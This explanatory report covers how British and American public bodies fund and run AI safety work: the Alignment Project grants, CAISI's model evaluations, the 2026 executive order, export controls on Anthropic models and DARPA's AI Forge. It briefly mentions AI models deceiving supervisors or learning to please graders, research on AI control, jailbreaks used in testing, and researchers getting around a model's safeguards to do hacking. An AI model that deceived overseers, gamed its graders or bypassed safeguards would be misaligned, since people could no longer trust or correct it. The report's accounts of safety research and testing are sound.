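AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports more than 300 applications. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the merit and potential impact of each proposal, and the institute chose the final 20, fewer than one in 15 of those submitted.

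Universities lead or share 17 of the 20 projects, and none of the companies that make the leading AI models takes part. Some projects are run by or for people who could use the results. The research center of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries, and another team is developing training for union members on the risks of AI. Two projects overlap with the European work on disinformation. The Alan Turing Institute is examining how AI-generated falsehoods could cause public disorder after a security incident, and a team from Oxford, McGill and the Montreal institute Mila is working on AI agents that help people judge whether information is true.

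The Challenge Fund opened on March 5, 2025, and has since closed. It paid for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and ways to get around a model's safeguards. Applicants had to show clearly how their research would have a practical effect, and to propose work that would not happen without the grant. The fund was open to universities and nonprofits in any country, but not to companies.

The Challenge Fund was faster than any of the calls for deepfake research because teams did not have to wait for a common deadline. The institute planned to answer a first application within two to four weeks, give shortlisted teams about two weeks to improve their plans with one of its researchers, and decide within another four weeks, so a team could expect a final answer within ten weeks. The institute also told applicants that their findings might feed into its own model testing and policy advice,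 which made it a likely user of the research it funded.

### How the Alignment Project chose its first grantees

The third program is much larger, and a coalition of governments, companies and charities pays for it. It started with £15 million. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects must address one of two questions:

1. How can people stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions, even if it tries to take them?
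2. How can people design AI systems that don't try?

Researchers in any country could apply. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organization, so most PhD students could not lead a project, though they could take part. The institute was willing to match independent researchers with a host. Companies could apply too, but the coalition might buy a share in the company instead of giving it a grant.

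AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the steps for the first round:

1. By September 10, 2025, each team sent a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timing, and 200 on the budget.
2. The institute's researchers checked the outlines against five criteria and planned to announce a shortlist on September 17.
3. Each shortlisted team worked with a "research sponsor", one of the institute's experts, to improve its plan and budget. Full applications were due on October 15.
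4. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The institute planned to tell applicants between November 5 and 19.

Proposals had to meet all five criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, originality, "actionability" and the team's ability to deliver. Actionability covers whether the project will produce something tangible and whether the team has a plan for getting its findings to people who can apply them.

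The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to the press release, the recipients are in eight countries.

The institute's own researchers read the outlines in the first stage, and at most one team in eight passed. A panel judged the second stage, and about six in ten passed. If the researchers kept to the timetable, they had five working days after the deadline to read 800 outlines, or about 160 a day, although they could have started on the early arrivals in August. In the earlier Systemic grants, outside reviewers made the first cut and the institute made the last. Using outside reviewers again might have saved some unusual ideas that didn't appeal to the institute's staff.

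Unlike the ANR in France, the institute gave rejected teams no individual feedback, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It did publish how many teams applied and how many reached the shortlist.

The UK AI Security Institute assigns a research sponsor to every shortlisted team, whereas France's ASTRID program bars applicants from discussing proposals with the defense ministry's experts during a call. A good sponsor can help fix a weak plan for a strong idea, particularly when the applicant is an economist new to AI safety. But a sponsor who has spent weeks on a proposal may want it to win, so the institute kept sponsors off the panel.

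The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and that other projects last six to 24. It probably recommended the shorter length because a four-month project starting in December would end in March, the last month of the government's financial year. The institute wanted work to begin within about two weeks of signing the funding agreement. When one applicant complained at a webinar that this left no time to hire anyone, the institute replied that teams could plan for recruitment and ask for a later start. It pays monthly in arrears, so a small nonprofit needs enough cash to cover salaries until the money arrives.

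In February 2026, about three months after the planned date for decisions, the institute announced the 60 winners. By then the fund had grown to £27 million. If the winners received all of it, the average project got £450,000.

### Three of the 60 projects

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asks how to build an AI system that is safe by design. One part of its system, "Scientist AI", tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. For example, it could record a forum post as something a person claimed, so that the model doesn't learn the claim as a fact. A second part divides the reasoning between two components:

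1. One component proposes a hypothesis.
2. The other checks it. LawZero trains this component to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own.
3. The two communicate in ordinary language, so that people can read the exchange.

The third step makes the system easier to supervise only if the written exchange matches what the components are computing, and a model's text may not match its computation.

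Bengio also sits on the expert board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus. The institute tells applicants that it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. When it announced the grants, it mentioned that Bengio founded LawZero but not that he advises the project, so readers can't tell how the institute handled this case.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues ask what rules and incentives would keep a deployed AI system useful and under control. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. A classic example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by offering what the item is worth to them, so the seller doesn't have to trust them.

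The team is modeling how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users over time and what trade-offs follow. It is also studying "memory design", which has no close equivalent among people because they cannot forget on command. For example, an AI assistant that buys goods for a customer may know the most that the customer would pay. If its designers make it forget that figure after each purchase, no seller can get it out of the assistant later. Results of this kind depend on the model responding to incentives as the theory assumes, and real models may not.

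Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make AI training more predictable. During training, a program called an optimizer gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers until its errors are small. Many settings of those numbers can give equally small errors, and researchers can't easily predict which one the optimizer will reach. One model might learn to be honest, while another with equally small errors might learn to please whoever grades it.

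Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use that distribution to estimate how likely training is to end in each kind of solution, and perhaps change the odds. The team will test the method at a larger scale and try to steer training toward a complex but well-behaved solution when a simpler, badly behaved one is available. Steering is the hardest part of the project because researchers must first be able to tell the two solutions apart.

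### An agenda without an outside user

The companies that train large models are the most likely users of alignment research, but they did not have to commit to using the results. Under the actionability criterion, applicants were to consider the needs of industry and regulators. They did not have to partner with a company or a regulator, whereas applicants for the EU's police topic had to recruit three police forces.

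The institute had no outside user to write the requirement, so its researchers wrote it themselves as *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. They describe its areas by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical, including information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, learning theory, cognitive science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and AI control. They say they chose areas they think the AI safety field underrates.

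The funded projects match the list fairly well. The institute names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. The Yale and MIT project belongs under economic theory, and the Stanford project is closest to learning theory. LawZero's project doesn't fit neatly under one discipline, which is consistent with the institute's promise to consider good ideas outside its list. But the institute picked these three to show the portfolio's range, so they aren't evidence of how it divided the money between theory and practical work on today's models.

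The agenda covers some areas in much more detail than others, and the institute attributes most of the difference to what its staff and their collaborators happened to have worked on. Applicants in areas with little detail had to guess what the institute would find relevant, without the lists of specific open problems available in the detailed areas. The institute planned to expand the less detailed areas in later versions.

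There is a good argument for letting researchers set the agenda here. Police officers know what a useful detector would do, but nobody yet knows what a reliable method of aligning a very capable system would look like, so there is no experienced user to ask. Letting researchers choose also allows the fund to support ideas that no company has asked for. The drawback is that a project can meet its research goals and still have no one ready to use the result, which happened to several DARPA tools even though they had intended users.

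The grant terms make it easier to pass on results. Grantees own whatever they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide license to use it and may extend that license to others. The project could let an AI company or another government use a method without further negotiation, though the terms don't oblige anyone to do so.

### What the companies pay for

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Anthropic also supplies computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no separate figure for its contribution. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes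 and the charity Schmidt Sciences.

Whether these companies influence the choice of projects depends on the company and the stage of the process. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not affect selection and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can receive grants. The dates support this, since teams applied in September and October 2025 and OpenAI's contribution became public in February 2026. At the average grant size, its money would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

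The general guidance for applicants is looser and lets each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. The institute also told applicants that only some funders would accept proposals from companies, and that limits on publishing results could depend on who funded the project. Anthropic and Amazon had been members since the launch, so they could have used these rights in the first round. The guidance doesn't identify which funders score proposals themselves. A funder with this right can decline to pay for a project it dislikes, but it can't stop another funder from paying.

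Companies also have ties to the fund through its advisers. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, is on both the fund's advisory board and OpenAI's board. Sydney Levine, another adviser, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The advisers guide the fund's direction, but the published rules give them no vote on individual grants.

OpenAI makes a reasonable case for paying outsiders. AI companies have the advantage in research that needs the newest models and huge amounts of computing, but OpenAI argues that they have none in many other kinds of research. Independent teams can test the assumptions behind a company's plans. Their work matters most if today's methods stop working on more capable systems, because a company that has built its safety work on those methods is badly placed to look for alternatives. The government's role also helps, because researchers who would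 hesitate to take money directly from OpenAI may accept it through a public fund with its own panel.

Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, calls £27 million "a rounding error" beside the sums going into AI development, and asks how seriously OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the government itself take the effort. OpenAI was then close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion, and its contribution was less than a thousandth of 1% of that. A company can't spend its valuation, but the comparison gives an idea of how small the contribution was for OpenAI.

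OpenAI's record on its own safety work makes the motive harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a *New Yorker* investigation that reported the company had dissolved two of its safety teams and removed safety from the list of main activities in its tax filings. A company can gain a reputation for supporting safety by funding outsiders while it does less itself. This criticism applies to OpenAI more than to the grants, since the 12 or so projects are equally useful whatever the donor's reasons.

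The more serious problem is that the institute tests the models of companies that help fund its grants, and it needs their cooperation. For the December 2026 result, it needed OpenAI's help to test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with the safeguards off. OpenAI's grant pays outside researchers, not the institute's testers, and the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer it. Still, the grant program could now lose a major donor if the institute and OpenAI publicly disagreed over a test. The December result doesn't suggest that the institute is holding back. It supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had given the model, a finding that a company might prefer not to see repeated. But because OpenAI had already published the rating, the result doesn't show whether the institute would contradict a donor.

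### The larger British program, and a second round that did not open

The Alignment Project is smaller than Safeguarded AI, another British program for AI safety research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, announced the £59 million program in 2024 to seek mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. The Alignment Project had about a quarter as much money at its launch and less than half as much after OpenAI and the others joined.

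ARIA concentrated its money on one idea, which could bring very large benefits or fail as a whole, while the institute spread its grants across 60 teams from many fields. ARIA also joined the coalition behind the Alignment Project. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, hoped that the two programs would work together on rigorous assurances for advanced AI.

By the standards of the field, though, the Alignment Project is large. Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of this kind of work, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's count. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

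In February 2026 the government promised that a second round of the program would open that summer, and in March the institute still expected it. By August, applications were closed and the institute thought it "unlikely" that it would run a similar program in 2026, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. It gave no reason, but said it expected to run other grant programs for academics.

A lack of money for the institute as a whole doesn't seem to explain the change. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, more than four times the value of the Alignment Project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will support research, technical standards and the testing of new AI systems, but doesn't specify a share for outside researchers. In the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity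 laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The maximum is about 36 times OpenAI's grant for alignment research, although credits cost a company less than their face value and may win it a long-term customer.

Without a second round, researchers who won grants have no guarantee of further funding, because the institute promised only to consider requests for more money. More than 700 applications failed in the first round. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, but it had not opened one by the end of 2026.

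## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the British institute's counterpart, but it has never run a grant program as large as the institute's. Its work comes from government instructions, agreements with AI companies and public consultations.

### From safety to innovation

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside NIST, the standards agency that had run the yearly tests for DARPA's MediFor program. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new list of tasks. He argued in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce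 Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

| Task | 2023 institute | 2025 Center |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for testing and securing AI | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of American companies' models, with their consent | Yes | Yes |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Risks to consumers and the labor market | Yes | Not listed |
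| Comparing American and foreign AI, and tracking who adopts foreign models | No | Yes |
| Looking for foreign influence in adversaries' models | No | Yes |
| Resisting foreign rules that burden American companies | No | Yes |

ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* is the source for the consumer and labor risks. The loss in the third row matters most to anyone working on deepfakes.

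MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the Center had kept its core mission under a new name. That is fair for testing, since the Center stayed inside NIST and remained the companies' contact. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It is much easier to demonstrate that a model writes working attack code than that a future model might deceive the people supervising it, which is one of the problems the British institute pays researchers to study.

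The Center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In September 2026 Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The Center's mission statement opens with the same sentence as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

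### Money, and where the work comes from

Congress approved the institute's initial funding in March 2024, about $10 million according to the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. DARPA spent almost three times as much on MediFor in 2018 alone. Neither Lutnick's 2025 announcement nor the June 2026 executive order on AI security sets a budget or staffing level for the Center. The order relies on money that agencies already have, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves it unclear who will pay for the new work.

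Because it has so little money, the Center depends on others for both the models it tests and the questions it studies. The White House and the Commerce Department can assign it tasks, as they did with its evaluations of Chinese models. Companies supply American models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026).

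Other agencies help decide what to test. The TRAINS task force brings together specialists from departments such as Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST. These specialists know which hacking or biological skills would be dangerous, so they are close to being the Center's end users. The Center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. The users of these evaluations are clearly the agencies, which need the results to choose between models.

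Outsiders can also take part by joining the institute's consortium or by responding to the drafts and requests for information that the Center publishes. The consortium had more than 280 member organizations by December 2024, and in 2026 NIST gave it a new focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement. Until February 22, 2027, anyone can comment on the Center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan a cyberattack. These two channels influence the Center's methods more than its choice of subjects. A newer channel is AI Forge, a research forum that the Center sponsors with DARPA.

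### Testing DeepSeek

The Center's best-known work compares Chinese models with American ones. The White House asked for these comparisons in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and the trade publication MeriTalk reports that the administration ordered the first one. Lutnick presented the result as "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". The administration thus had an interest in a particular result.

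That first evaluation, in September 2025, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for scoring models. In the security tests, the testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The Center also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

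In April 2026 the Center tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It wanted to know how far the model was behind the best American ones, and worked roughly like this:

1. The testers chose nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
2. They included two sets of problems that developers could not have trained on. One was PortBench, a software test that the Center built itself.
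3. They ran DeepSeek V4 and three American models at high reasoning settings.
4. They combined the scores into one measure of capability and compared it with the progress of American models over time.

These are six of the nine benchmarks, as NIST published them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
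| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |

The Center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Center gave the model this credit even though the administration wanted to show American superiority.

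The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 is at most seven points behind GPT-5.5 on five of these six benchmarks, but 34 points behind on PortBench. One explanation is that published problems end up in training data, which raises scores on the older tests. But GPT-5.4 mini scores 32 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, a drop similar to DeepSeek's 30, so PortBench may be harder and therefore better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while PortBench's problems stay private.

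DeepSeek had no say in the Center's evaluation. It releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. The weights are also public for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Center evaluated in November 2025, and for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai that the Center assessed in 2026.

### Early access to American models

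In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began drafting an order on such models. Trump first postponed it, saying that he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on June 2. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

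1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies test the model's hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

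The Center has no guaranteed role in these steps. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but NIST is not among the advisers the order names on which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian one, would decide which models are covered. The tests also cover only hacking, whereas the Center's 2025 mandate includes biological and chemical weapons.

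A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter to the White House, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe software, and asked the administration to let it publish where possible (Budd, 2026). The Center published its assessments of the two Z.ai models after the reported instruction, the first on June 16, so the pause either ended or did not apply to Chinese models.

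### Export controls, and whether this is licensing

On June 12 the Commerce Department banned anyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

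The government imposed export controls after reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. One official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another, quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

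On June 26 Lutnick let trusted partners on a list use Mythos 5 without a license, and on June 30 his department lifted the remaining controls after a review. The Center belongs to the same department, but what it contributed to the review is unclear.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who they were. The government approved a wide release by July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. It also warns that an administration could use secret approvals to favor a friendly company or political party. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had similarly described the order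 as involuntary preapproval as soon as Trump signed it.

The administration can cite a clause in the order denying that it authorizes any licensing requirement. But the clause covers only one section of the order and does not limit the export-law powers that the government used against Anthropic. The critics' description seems right for June 2026, because two companies needed officials' agreement that month before the public could use their models. It is harder to judge from August on, because the process has been secret since then.

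Other critics think the order is too weak. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, published in *Just Security*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) praises the order's structure but regrets that it isn't mandatory. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The two groups' complaints are compatible, since a published law could bind every developer and also limit what officials may demand. The Center for American Progress itself asks Congress for a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because it fears that a condition about cyberweapons could grow into one about opinions.

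### A requirement that outsiders cannot read

The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. The work took two months, compared with about two years for the EU's police topic on disinformation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government would test, had reviewed a draft in late July and sent in edits, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. A White House official said that the administration was consulting "many more" companies.

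The White House chose to show the finished text only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) complains that outsiders don't know which companies it covers, what the criteria are or who the trusted partners are. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for its release, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked, among other things, whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. They evidently can in some cases, since the British institute reported on GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

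Britain's Home Office also kept its framework for deepfake detectors secret, but nobody needs its approval to release a detector. The White House could protect the test questions without hiding the list of covered companies or the rules for choosing partners.

### Synthetic media after 2023

The original institute worked on synthetic media. On April 29, 2024, NIST invited comments on a draft guide to reducing the risks of synthetic content. Adobe, which makes image generators, responded, as did trade groups for software companies, music publishers and record labels. The final version, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), came out that November. It surveys ways to record where a file came from, mark AI-generated content with labels or watermarks, detect fakes, and stop generators from producing child abuse images or sexual images of real people. Because it sets no pass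 marks for these tools, a police laboratory could use it to learn which kinds exist but not to choose a product.

NIST also opened a new test series in 2024, NIST GenAI, in which some teams build generators and others try to tell the output from human work. It began with text, which the earlier tests for DARPA had not covered. Because each side gives the other fresh material, the series can keep up with new generators better than a fixed collection of fakes.

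The money came from elsewhere. In November 2024 the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Governments and foundations used the occasion to announce more than $11 million for research on synthetic content:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation, a US charity | $3 million |
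| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia's national science agency | About $1.4 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and charities | $1 million |

The total includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. Some of the money was not new, because the Knight Foundation included existing grants and the AI Safety Fund used money it had already committed. The American share was meant for building AI capacity in developing countries, and synthetic content was only one part of that. None of the money gave the US institute its own research budget for deepfakes.

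Little of this work appears to have continued at the Center. The guide is still available, but the publications NIST lists for the Center since it was renamed cover the security of AI agents, evaluation methods, monitoring and Chinese models. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so the American contribution is unlikely to have lasted. The international network continues as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and has published advice on measuring AI systems. South Korea's commitment was due to run for four years and did not depend on the United States, so it was more likely to survive.

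### What companies have to agree to

The Center can test a Chinese model with public weights at any time and publish the scores, most of which any well-equipped laboratory can check. It can test an unreleased American model only if the company agrees to share it. The company also decides whether testers get a version without safeguards, which they need to find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Outside researchers can buy access to the released product, but they usually see only the version with safeguards.

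The 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results. Suppose the Center finds that a new model can break into hospital networks. The company could fix the problem, delay the release or judge the risk acceptable, and the hospitals might never learn which. Under the 2026 process, hospitals could hear of the finding early if officials and the company chose them as trusted partners, but they could not see the assessment, and those left out could not find out why.

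New methods could make companies more willing to share. The Center has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without the owner handing it over. Such software might let a tester run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST also announced the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, which grades models on data that NIST has not released. Developers still have to submit their models, so the public record will contain only those they choose to enter.

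## AI Forge, a US forum that lists problems for universities

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also helps steer university research. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a program led by DARPA, with the Center and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. The program would cover AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA and NSF announced it, under the name AI Forge, on June 1, 2026.

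For AI Forge, DARPA publishes a list of research problems, revises it every six months and pays university teams for up to a year at a time. SemaFor, by contrast, had a single call, fixed phases and a planned end. In the launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge argues that some risky work needs both the huge models and computing power of companies and the deep research of universities.

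### Who wrote the list

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the first report on "Critical AI Challenges for National Security", the participants reached a consensus on the problems. DARPA also drew on the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote it.

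Future users therefore had a documented role in defining the requirement, unlike in MediFor or SemaFor. But a chief AI officer oversees AI for a whole agency and may know little about an analyst's daily work. DARPA does not mention university researchers, who were to do the research, among the workshop's participants.

DARPA pays universities to work on these problems because, in its view, companies neglect them for lack of a quick commercial payoff. This argument is more convincing for building an AI agent that handles both secret and unclassified files, which few private customers need, than for stopping agents from leaking data, which every company that sells agents has a reason to do. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, an article for a company that sells grant-writing software, notes that Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for similar safety research.

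GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's online platform, lists 13 government sponsors in *About AI Forge*. Besides DARPA, NSF and the Center, they include the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, and the intelligence community and its research agency, IARPA. The Pentagon's innovation unit, which bought Hive's deepfake detectors in 2024, is also a sponsor.

### The cycle

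1. DARPA publishes the list of challenges.
2. Universities join the forum. In June 2026 DARPA asked each university for one description of its AI research, computing facilities and defense partnerships, and received nearly 130 replies.
3. Riverside Research, which administers the awards, sends members a call for proposals. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge.
4. A governing council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
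5. The teams present, and the council chooses the winners.
6. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university for a 12-month project, which DARPA calls a Project Venture.
7. The teams demonstrate their results to the council.

The council makes both decisions, but GovSignals does not list its members on the forum's site.

Each university can submit only one abstract, so a small college gets as many entries as MIT. At a large university, the administration may have to choose between several good ideas before the council sees any of them. Researchers can partly get around this by joining another university's team, which does not count against their own university's limit. GovSignals listed 129 institutions in late August, but not Stanford, Princeton or Caltech.

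According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first round of applications had closed by late August, about two months after the universities' replies were due. That is fast for DARPA, but the Action Plan was already a year old by then.

### Money and rules

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request for information, gives the size of a project as "$750K to $3M or higher". The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million, which had to cover salaries, overhead and subcontractors. The cap did not include computing. Teams estimated the cloud computing or model credits they needed, and DARPA set no fixed limit.

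The cap is high for one year of university research. It matches the average yearly funding in the Pentagon's program for large university teams, which awarded $150 million to 20 teams in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). Those awards average $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year.

DARPA expects teams to share what they make. In June it told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond. The forum now encourages the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, though teams can use a similar license if the government agrees. An AI company or a foreign army could therefore adopt a team's defensive tool for free. For most security software this is acceptable, since outsiders who can read the code also find its mistakes.

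The rules on who can take part are stricter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, but the team has to file a justification for each and get approval before the pitch. This could slow laboratories that depend on foreign doctoral students. By contrast, Britain's Alignment Project accepted applicants from any country.

### The first and second lists

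DARPA's definitions are broad. Interpretability covers both a system's outward behavior and what happens inside the model. Control means building systems that reliably do what people intend, so it covers both questions the British institute put to its applicants. Adversarial robustness means a system keeps working while someone deliberately attacks it. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's home page, adds AI assurance as a fourth area in the second list. AI assurance concerns the evidence for trusting a system with a particular mission.

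| Area | First list, June 2026 | Second list, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI interpretability | Causes of a model's behavior; failures after long interactions; automated explanations; explaining AI agents; evaluating AI for scientific discovery | Predict emerging failure; establish causal accountability |
| AI control | Verifiable steerability; provenance; secure sandboxes for agents; intervention while a system runs; evaluations that predict performance | Enforce authorized bounds; verify steerability as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous research and experimentation |
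| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; adaptive adversaries; groups of agents; continual learning; credible benchmarks | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries; sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption |
| AI assurance | None | Verify scientific outputs of AI that exceeds human expertise; maintain defensible mission assurance over time |

The list shrank from 15 challenges to nine, and much of the new area reuses earlier material. In June, DARPA had put the evaluation of AI scientists under interpretability and mission assurance under control. Its new wording for mission assurance adds "over time". An official who approves a system in January needs to know whether the approval is still justified in July, after the software and the enemy have changed.

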